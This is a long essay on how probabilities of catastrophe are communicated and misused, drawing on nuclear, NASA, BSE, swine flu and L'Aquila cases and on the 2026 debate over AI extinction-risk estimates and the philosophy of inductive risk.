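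According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short Nuclear Regulatory Commission history also written by Wellock, risk assessment was "dead" for two months until the Three Mile Island accident revived it. Official inquiries into the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the commission's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and inspections. The commission later produced an updated and extended study and, in 1989, set up a committee of American and foreign experts to review it. Wellock thinks the method became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

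### One in 100,000 at NASA

The Reactor Safety Study's number stayed the same as its caveats were lost, but at NASA the number changed with the seniority of the person giving it. In Feynman's appendix to the Challenger inquiry, engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. The appendix gives a more detailed example about the shuttle's main engines. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 300, an engineer at the manufacturer put it at 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA management, to whom the Marshall engineers reported, again said 1 in 100,000.

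Feynman thought NASA's managers might have given their figure to convince the government that the agency was nearly perfect and so keep its funding, or they might have sincerely believed it. If they believed it, they must have communicated extremely poorly with their engineers. Either way, their estimate had no good basis in experience. About one in 25 of all earlier rocket flights had failed, and Feynman thought great care might bring this down to around one in 100.

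The shuttle program eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or one in every 68 flights. Two losses are too few to give a precise rate, but they fit the engineers' estimate well. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

### "Most unlikely"

A caveat can also be lost when an estimate contains no number. In the late 1980s, British cattle were dying of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a brain disease also called mad cow disease. The government asked a group of scientists led by the zoologist Richard Southwood whether it could harm people. In February 1989 they reported that this was "most unlikely", without giving a probability. They added that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

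In 2000 a public inquiry chaired by the judge Nicholas Phillips found that, in the years after the report, people had repeatedly cited it as if it had scientifically established that the risk was remote, when the scientists had offered only a provisional opinion. People had stopped mentioning the scientists' warning that they might be wrong. Similarly, an Italian official's reassurance before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake went further than the science supported.

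The inquiry found that ministers believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an overreaction. It did not accuse them of lying. In November 1989 the government banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food, which went further than Southwood's group had recommended. But officials who saw the ban as a precaution against a remote risk had less reason to enforce it strictly, and the inquiry found serious failures of enforcement.

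In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people, and many felt betrayed. About 180 people in Britain have died of the human form of the disease, far fewer than the more than 100,000 deaths that some modelers could not rule out around the time of the inquiry. Such figures were upper limits, and people who quoted them as predictions were also dropping a caveat.

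### What audiences do with small probabilities

These histories show that caveats disappeared, but not how much that affected listeners. The four experiments below can help answer that question, although none involved a forecast of catastrophe.

*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, a 1993 paper by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey, describes laboratory auctions in which participants faced a known chance of losing real money and bid for insurance against it. When the loss was fairly likely, bids tended to be close to the expected loss. When the chance was 1 percent, some people bid nothing, while others bid several times the expected loss. If the possible loss were $40, the expected loss would be 40 cents, but few people would bid close to that.

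If forecasts of disaster split people in the same way, publishing a low probability could reassure half of an audience and alarm the other half, and the average reaction would describe hardly anyone. Sunstein would also be right about only some people. But the experiment involved small, clearly defined losses and probabilities that nobody disputed. A one in a million chance of disaster is 10,000 times smaller than 1 percent, and people who hear it must also decide whether to trust the source. The split is therefore a reason to look beyond averages when testing how people react to such forecasts, but it can't be used to predict how many people would dismiss a particular one.

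Wording can matter as much as the probability itself. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked participants to advise a woman with migraines about a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only about a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". People who translated the two phrases into numbers gave them nearly the same probability, a little over 30 percent. The first phrase directs attention to the chance that the treatment works, and the second to the chance that it doesn't.

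"A small chance" and "unlikely" differ in the same way. Southwood's group called it "most unlikely" that BSE would infect people, which points readers towards doing nothing. If the group had written that there was a small chance of it, readers might have concluded that the government should prepare. This result probably applies to catastrophe forecasts better than the insurance result does, because officials often describe such risks in words. However, the participants were choosing whether to try for something good with a probability of around one in three. The effect could be weaker or stronger when people are deciding how to avoid something terrible and very improbable.

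People can also misread numerical forecasts. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes gave about 4,000 American adults forecasts of an imaginary Senate race, showing each candidate's expected share of the vote, the chance of winning, or both. A candidate expected to get 55 percent of the vote can have a close to 90 percent chance of winning, and people who saw the chance of winning were more confident about the result. In a second experiment, participants played a game in which voting cost money but could help their side win more. They were somewhat less willing to vote when the odds were lopsided, while differences in expected vote share had no clear effect.

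This is fairly good evidence that probabilities can discourage people from voting in a game, and weaker evidence that election forecasts lower turnout. Real voters have other reasons to vote, such as habit or a sense of duty, and many never see a forecast. The comparison with catastrophes is weaker still. One vote matters only if the race is close, so it makes some sense to stay home when it isn't, but a precaution against a disaster can be worth taking even if the disaster is very unlikely. Even so, someone who hears that humanity has a 99.62 percent chance of avoiding extinction from AI might conclude, like a voter whose candidate is far ahead, that no more effort is needed.

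Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce public trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

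Fear of losing trust is a poor excuse for hiding the margin of error in ordinary statistics. It may be a better one for a catastrophe forecast, because the uncertainty is so much larger. An unemployment figure might be off by a few percent. If the Reactor Safety Study had allowed for an error of a factor of 100 instead of five, its published range for the yearly chance of a core melt at any one reactor would have run from one in 200 to one in 2 million.

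## Whether to give a number at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should stop relying on probabilities of AI extinction. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask readers to imagine hearing that aliens have an 80 percent chance of landing on Earth within ten years. They say nobody would act on that without asking for evidence, and they want policymakers to treat AI forecasts the same way. In their view, a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept.

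### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by counting similar cases, reasoning from a trusted model, or pointing to a record of good judgment. Counting works well for car insurance, where the choice of past data might change an estimate by only 20 percent. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

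Models have the same gap. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming it needs about as many computations as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, we can't infer from it what the AI would do.

That leaves judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that nobody can check it. In it, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never answers below 1 percent and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing with 95 percent confidence that the other forecaster is better would take about 100 million graded forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

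These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a probability below 1 percent, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Organizers could therefore test whether someone exaggerates rare risks this badly. The more serious problem is that they still couldn't test whether skill at estimating such risks carries over to AI extinction.

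Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI is powerful, and in parts of the AI safety movement a high P(doom) has become a sign of commitment. The essay leaves aside reasons why estimates might be too low, on the grounds that people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions have to justify those estimates. That is reasonable in a debate about restrictions, but people also use low estimates to argue against precautions, and those estimates are no better founded.

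The essay asks forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, not to stop publishing. It also recommends forecasting nearer events that people can check, such as AI's effects on jobs. In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant* calls AI transformative and takes seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. Someone can believe all of that and still think nobody can calculate the odds of extinction.

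### "Negligible" is also an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their 2024 essay asked whether policies shouldn't also do so if the risk is high. The reader also doubted that anyone who finds the risk impossible to estimate could be confident that restricting AI would increase it.

The second point is weaker than the first. A villager can know that blocking a spillway makes a dam more dangerous without knowing how dangerous the dam is. But anyone who says a costly precaution isn't worth taking must believe the risk is below some level, even if they refuse to say what that level is.

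A product manager at Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied similarly that people who avoid numbers still use words such as "negligible", which listeners interpret in very different ways. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant, their answers differed widely. Numbers also let people say how much a piece of news would change their minds. In the manager's example, a skeptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1 percent. If the attack happened, the skeptic would raise that estimate of AI risk to one in 1,000.

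Those three numbers are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of an attack, followed by a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, already gives a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, ten times the skeptic's total. This is a reason to give numbers, because nobody could have found the mistake if the skeptic had said "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "more worried".

The manager also described a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The site's combined forecast was 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article predicting that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on February 24. The forecast was useful, but there have been many wars, and the answer came within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind.

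People who feel obliged to give a number can also be badly wrong. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Asked how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is within 50 years, he says 5 percent because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so the answer he meant to be humble is about 700 times too high.

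Some decisions need only an estimate of how much an action would change the risk. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. Gowers, a mathematician, admits to not knowing how worried to be. But the calculation assumes that the risk is at least 0.1 percent, since otherwise it couldn't fall by that much. If the 2023 skeptics' estimate of 0.12 percent is right, mathematicians would have to eliminate five sixths of the risk to achieve this reduction.

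### More than 10 percent within a decade

In September 2026 an unusually high number drew the same complaints. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure that AI far more capable than people acts as people intend. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered the risk from existing models low.

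Other researchers supported the warning. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic said more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing center, also saw a meaningful risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, instead complained of a "doom loop" of fears about unemployment and the end of humanity. *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (Claims Journal, 2026) shows that he was responding to Coxon's post, not to Hubinger's estimate. Michael gave no probability of his own, so people can dismiss a warning without offering a low estimate.

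Several writers objected to giving any number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that the public takes a senior researcher's "10%" as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, called these figures subjective hunches presented as statistics. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who has given such a figure himself, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

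The critics are right that nobody has the data to calculate 10 percent, but the same is true of 0.38 percent. If this makes Hubinger's estimate worthless, the lower estimates can't be used to refute it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, says the 10 percent lends authority to an "otherwise wild claim". Calling the claim wild is also a judgment about how likely it is, so it needs an argument too.

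The number changed as it spread, much as reassuring ones do. Maxwell's headline changed "more than 10 percent" to 10 percent. Shendruk gave the deadline as 2030, which was roughly Coxon's, while Hubinger had allowed ten years. At a constant yearly rate, 10 percent over ten years is about 4 percent by the end of 2030. Wright noted that Hubinger had once put the chance of "existential risk from AI" at around 80 percent. The difference doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind, because existential risk usually includes outcomes that leave people alive, such as a permanent loss of control, and the earlier figure had no ten-year limit.

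Other critics suspected marketing, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. An Anthropic researcher replied that the staff were simply scared. There is some evidence against the critics' suspicion. Coxon said he had left two months before his shares would have vested, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* describes the warning as a possible complication for the company's share offering. Whatever a speaker's motives, they are a reason to check the number, but Hubinger's came with almost no support that anyone could examine.

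Harford asks what such forecasts are for. Many serve as small talk, attract attention or build a reputation, and even an accurate one may be useless for decisions. He retells scenario planner Kees van der Heijden's story about a large maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered that the power might come from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, an accurate P(doom) would not tell a government which laws to pass.

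Harford doubts that swapping P(doom) estimates is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI. This exchange did start one, and a former British Treasury minister responded by calling for an international treaty on superintelligent AI. But many of the articles that followed were about whether the 10 percent figure meant anything. A plain statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence might have led to better questions.

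### A pandemic without odds

Leaving out numbers doesn't prevent alarm. In February 1976 a soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, from a strain of swine flu that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that up to 230 soldiers had caught it. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reconstructed the government's response in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study commissioned by the US health secretary.

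The government's scientific advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible, but nobody made them say how likely it was. Their private guesses, which they gave afterwards, ranged from about 2 to 20 percent. The warnings grew stronger as they moved up through the government. The head of the CDC wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Within days, the health secretary told the White House budget office that there would be a major epidemic, and that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans.

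On March 24 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. More than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the vaccinations in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. There was about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

That outcome doesn't prove the decision wrong. At odds of 2 to 20 percent, no pandemic was always the most likely result, and a 2 percent chance of a million deaths means 20,000 expected deaths. Even the lowest guess could have justified making the vaccine, but it gave much less reason to commit in March to injecting everyone in October. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked about stockpiling the vaccine and waiting to see whether the virus spread. Neustadt and Fineberg criticized officials for deciding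 more than they had to and for not planning when to reconsider. If the advisers had written down 10 percent in March, somebody might have asked them for a new figure in September, after a southern hemisphere winter without an outbreak.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also can't distinguish strong evidence that a disaster is unlikely from a lack of evidence either way. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes measures that can. An analyst divides an expert's view into evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. Then

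Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might have stars too. The probability estimated from the visible sides alone is 1/3.

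The concerned group in the 2023 project began with a median estimate of 25 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2100. That estimate could come from C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance (I = 0), in which case Belief and Plausibility are both 25 percent. It could also come from C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, in which case Belief is only 0.1 percent and Plausibility is 99.7 percent. More research would change little in the first case but would be extremely valuable in the second.

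Suppose two experts with separate evidence are 15 and 20 percent confident that AI will cause a catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, combined Belief is

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32

and Plausibility is 100 percent, since neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. If the rest is evidence against it, the two agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3 percent and Plausibility is 32 percent. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales what is left, and both measures become 0.03/0.71, or 4.2 percent. An analyst who considers the experts only 30 percent reliable can also shift 70 percent of each view to ignorance before combining them.

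| The rest of each expert's view | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Same | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Same, but experts only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Same | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |

The same two statements therefore give a Belief anywhere from 3 to 32 percent. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange and varied results, and that experts would be guessing at these quantities just as they guess at probabilities. A campaigner could quote the 100 percent Plausibility and an official the 3 percent Belief, and most listeners would hear both as probabilities. Lohn's simplest recommendation, which avoids most of these problems, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the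 evidence is that it won't. The forecasters behind the 0.12 percent estimate would then have had to say whether they had good evidence of safety or just saw no good evidence of danger.

### When the extremes matter most

Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo have a more basic objection. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2022), which uses the Covid-19 pandemic as its main example, they argue that single forecasts are useless for quantities dominated by rare extremes. Statisticians call such quantities fat-tailed. Suppose every outbreak of some kind kills at least 1,000 people, and the chance that it kills more than x is

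P(deaths > x) = (1,000 / x)^0.5

Half of these outbreaks kill fewer than 4,000 people, but one in ten kills more than 100,000, one in 100 more than 10 million, and one in 1,000 more than a billion. From one in ten onward, each step is ten times less likely and 100 times deadlier, so it adds more to the expected loss than the step before. A single forecast of 4,000 would be sensible and often close, but it would give no warning of the deadliest outbreaks. Taleb and colleagues conclude that policy should depend on how bad the extremes could be, and that governments should act early against threats that spread and multiply.

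Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that superforecasting research was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, not to measure the risk of extreme events. That purpose required questions that would be resolved soon. They saw the two approaches as complementary, since superforecasting tries to detect real threats without many false alarms, while Taleb and colleagues accept many false alarms to avoid missing a catastrophe. But they asked how Taleb and colleagues could decide which alarms justify drastic action without some private sense of how likely each disaster is. They also conceded that nobody knows how much their own methods improve judgments about rare, extreme events.

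Taleb and colleagues are right that the typical case is a poor guide to the worst one, but precautions cost money and sometimes kill people, as in 1976, and a government can't take all of them. Estimating the extremes is no easier than forecasting. The blogger Titotal extended the pattern of death tolls in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and got a chance of three in a billion over 50 years. Titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the data span three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends them by another seven. If the line through the data curved slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower.

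### Whether forecasting is worth paying for

In 2026 a forecaster who had once ranked first on Manifold called on effective altruists to stop funding forecasting. The forecaster estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on it, including tens of millions for the Forecasting Research Institute. Money spent on other causes had produced visible results, such as hens out of cages and fewer deaths from malaria, but the forecaster knew of no important decision that forecasting had clearly improved. The forecaster also argued that forecasting is easy to mistake for useful work because it is fun.

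The institute's chief executive shared many of these concerns, saying that forecasting's impact had been "far from the dream" and that finding people who forecast AI accurately was still a big challenge. The chief executive had been "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters had forecast AI capabilities, and said it was also hard to fit forecasts to the decisions policymakers face. In the institute's defense, the chief executive said that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and that it had advised senior American security officials, but that most of the details were confidential.

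Confidential successes can't settle a public argument, and the chief executive has an obvious interest in the outcome. Any influence on the companies may also not have been beneficial. One reader worried that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have weakened the companies' policies. The chief executive answered that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them, where experts and superforecasters tend to agree.

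The clearest public example comes from the 2022 tournament, whose participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years. Their forecasts helped persuade Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, to fund harder tests. That decision relied on forecasts of test scores, which Narayanan and Kapoor also consider worth making, and didn't require anyone to know the probability of extinction.

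## Whether forecasters answer for the use of their numbers

The reader who feared that superforecasters' low estimates had weakened AI companies' safety policies was holding forecasters responsible for what other people did with their numbers. A forecaster could reply that the estimate was honest and that the companies made their own decisions. The argument against that reply has four premises:

1. The forecaster can foresee that people will misuse the number.
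2. The number contributes to the misuse.
3. The forecaster could reduce the misuse at modest cost.
4. No weightier duty forbids doing so.

If all four premises hold, the forecaster ought to take those steps and shares the blame if harm follows from leaving them out. A good test of the premises is a 2012 case in which an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison after a public reassurance that preceded an earthquake, though the argument doesn't imply that anyone should go to prison.

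### L'Aquila in 2009

L'Aquila is a medieval city in one of Italy's most dangerous earthquake zones, and earthquakes largely destroyed it in 1461 and 1703. A long swarm of small tremors began there in October 2008. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) gives a prosecutor's count of 69 tremors in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March. Meanwhile Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was frightening people with earthquake predictions based on radon gas, a method that nobody has shown to work.

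On March 30 a stronger shock, of magnitude 4.1, hit the city. Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Civil Protection Department, sent the government's scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, to meet there the next day. *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015) describes a phone call in which Bertolaso told a local official that the meeting was a "media operation" to reassure the public and "shut up" a technician.

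Before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, a hydraulic engineer named Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave a television interview. He said there was "no danger" and that scientists kept telling him the tremors were a good sign because they discharged energy. When the journalist suggested that everyone have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended the local red. Most scientists reject the idea that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely.

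The meeting lasted about an hour, and nearly a dozen local officials and other non-scientists sat in. Asked whether the swarm could lead to an earthquake like the one in 1703, Enzo Boschi, head of the national geophysics institute, said this was unlikely in the short term but that "the possibility cannot be totally excluded". The commission's vice president, Franco Barberi, raised the energy idea, and nobody objected. Two of the scientists later told prosecutors they strongly disagreed with it.

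Barberi and De Bernardinis then held a press conference with the mayor and a regional official. (EPS News' *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015) reports that no scientists were there, but Barberi was a volcanologist.) After the meeting, De Bernardinis told the public not to expect larger tremors. Boschi says he heard about the press conference only after returning to Rome. The commission did not issue its usual written statement, and nobody prepared the minutes until after the earthquake.

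Shortly before 11 p.m. on April 5, another strong tremor shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, had grown up in a family that always spent the night outside after a tremor. This time he remembered the official assurances and persuaded his wife and daughter to stay in their apartment. Maurizio Cora, a lawyer, and his family also stayed home, "changing our usual habit". At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people, including Vittorini's wife and daughter and Cora's wife and two daughters.

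### What the trial was about

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and the six scientists with manslaughter. According to Eos, an earth science magazine, the case covered 29 of the deaths. More than 5,000 scientists signed an open letter saying that the men essentially faced charges for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. Many people still believe this account of the charges, and Mackinnon (2014) repeated it in a news agency report on the appeal.

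Scotti explains in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* that the judge, Marco Billi, accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake. He convicted the seven men because Italian law required the commission to assess risks and inform people clearly, and he found that it had done neither. He reasoned that if nobody can predict an earthquake, nobody can predict that there won't be one either. The prosecutor also complained that the commission had barely discussed the city's fragile buildings, although a 1999 survey compiled by Franco Barberi, one of the convicted men, had listed more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila with a medium to high risk of collapse. In October 2012 Billi sentenced all seven to six years in prison.

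In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. According to *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015), the judges considered the commission's legal duties too vague to support a conviction and thought the scientists should be judged only on how well they had followed the science of the time. They agreed that official reassurances had led some victims to stay indoors, but blamed only De Bernardinis for those reassurances. Italy's supreme court upheld the decision in November 2015. The prosecutor at the supreme court had argued that the experts' message, that the risk had neither risen nor fallen, was "neutral" and should have made De Bernardinis more cautious. The Italian news agency AGI (2016) reported that a court had also acquitted Bertolaso.

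The appeal court's view of the science is harder to defend. The judges said there had been no reason to think the swarm increased the risk, and that scientists had taken this possibility seriously only since L'Aquila. But in 1988 the engineer Giuseppe Grandori and colleagues had studied swarms in three other parts of Italy and found that a medium-sized shock preceded a major earthquake within days about 2 percent of the time. Grandori thought the same was probably true around L'Aquila. If the major earthquake would be as deadly as the one that came, the expected loss is

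0.02 × 309 ≈ 6 deaths

A major earthquake was still very unlikely, so Boschi's answer was reasonable. But the risk was far higher than in a normal week, and people would not have learned that from either "no danger" or a "neutral" message.

### Foresight, contribution and cost

Boschi later said that the scientists had not understood that the meeting was meant to calm people. They could still have foreseen that officials would turn their remarks into a public message, since officials were in the room and the agenda included how to warn the population. They had less reason to expect the claim about energy, which De Bernardinis made before the meeting.

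Publishers of AI forecasts have had more warning about how their numbers may be used. Fannie Mae's chief executive cited the study the company had commissioned when he addressed senators, and people used the Reactor Safety Study to argue that nuclear power was safe. The argument applies mainly to publishers, because an individual who answers a tournament's questions knows much less than its publisher about who will quote the result.

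Showing that a number contributed to the harm is much harder. For each victim, Billi asked what they had done after earlier tremors, whether they had heard the commission's conclusions, and whether they had then behaved differently. He excluded some deaths, such as that of an elderly woman who was too frail to spend a night outside and slept near her door instead. Her roof fell before she could get out. The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter* reports that the appeal judges found that only De Bernardinis's words had a proven link to victims' actions.

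Moral responsibility doesn't require the same proof as a criminal conviction. But for a forecast of AI catastrophe, nobody has evidence comparable to the L'Aquila families' testimony. Officials can also dismiss a risk without any number, as the Pentagon's Emil Michael did. The premise is more plausible when a low estimate is the main reason given for dismissing a risk, as in the essay that relied on the skeptics' 0.12 percent.

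In L'Aquila, any of the six scientists could easily have reduced the misuse by saying at the meeting that the tremors were not a good sign. John Mutter, a seismologist at Columbia University, refused to sign the open letter because he thought the scientists should have reminded people of their earthquake drills. He thought they deserved a fine or censure, but not prison. After the appeal, Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey called the scientists' analysis technically correct, but told Physics World (*L'Aquila verdict quashed*) that seismologists need to take responsibility for how people communicate such information.

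Caveats can fail to prevent misuse, as they did with the Reactor Safety Study, which had plenty of them. Punishing scientists for what others say might also lead them to stop giving advice. Boschi said after the charges that he no longer answered journalists' questions. Officials also take a risk when they raise the alarm. In 1985 Italy's head of civil protection ordered the evacuation of several Tuscan villages because of an earthquake swarm. No major earthquake followed, and he was investigated for causing panic.

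### Inductive risk

Forecasters' duty to report what they know and leave the decisions to others may outweigh any duty to answer for how their numbers are used. Thomas Jordan, who chaired an international review of the L'Aquila events, said that scientists should present information about hazards and that decision-makers should weigh it alongside other considerations. Many philosophers have held a similar ideal of value-free science, in which moral and political values play no part in judging whether a claim is true. One reason for this ideal is democratic, since voters did not choose the experts.

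Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot entirely avoid value judgments in their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

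Expected loss makes this more precise. Let p be the probability that something is dangerous, H the harm of wrongly calling it safe, and C the cost of wrongly calling it dangerous. Calling it safe has the lower expected loss only if

p × H < (1 − p) × C

If wrongly calling a risk safe is as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, the probability of harm has to be below 50 percent to justify calling it safe. If wrongly calling it safe is 99 times worse, the probability has to be below 1 percent. The evidence determines the probability, but only a value judgment can determine how bad each mistake is.

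Rudner asked how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be before they tested the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever consciously considered the question. Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million appeared in print six years later.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists face it throughout their work. Researchers who test whether dioxins cause cancer in animals have to choose a standard of statistical significance. A stricter standard makes them less likely to blame a harmless dose but more likely to miss a real danger. Officials who read only the conclusion cannot weigh such choices. Douglas thinks that because people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, scientists have to consider the predictable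 consequences of being wrong.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should give the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs to be surer than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. Both can use the same probability, but no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits them both. In L'Aquila, a family in an old stone house, a family in a modern one and a mayor considering an evacuation could all have used the 2 percent, even if they made different decisions.

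Rudner had already answered this objection in 1953. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2 percent, and has to decide that the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept even this kind of hypothesis. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view and admitted that these difficulties "may be fatal".

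According to *Inductive Risk*, an overview of the debate, some philosophers think scientists can avoid the problem by withholding judgment or leaving it to others. Gregor Betz defends value-free advice by arguing that an adviser who is unsure of a claim can weaken it, for example by giving a range, listing outcomes that nobody can rule out, or stating what follows from a given assumption. He thinks enough hedging makes the statement as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic, with too small a chance of error to affect any decision. He cites guidelines for the UN's climate panel, which tell authors to say when a process is poorly understood instead of inventing a precise figure.

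Hedging protects an adviser from saying something false, but it can leave out what people need to know. "We cannot rule out a major earthquake this week" is true in L'Aquila every week, so it can't help a family decide which night to spend outside. An adviser who says the risk is much higher than usual is making a claim that could be wrong. Betz's approach works best when listeners can use a range or a list of possibilities, and when somebody will pass it on without changing it.

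### Choosing one figure

A forecaster often has to publish one number. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers cannot avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to report. For example, a forecaster summarizing the five invented forecasts of an AI disaster, which range from 0.001 to 20 percent, has to choose between a geometric mean of odds of 0.22 percent, a median of 0.4 percent and a mean of 5.1 percent.

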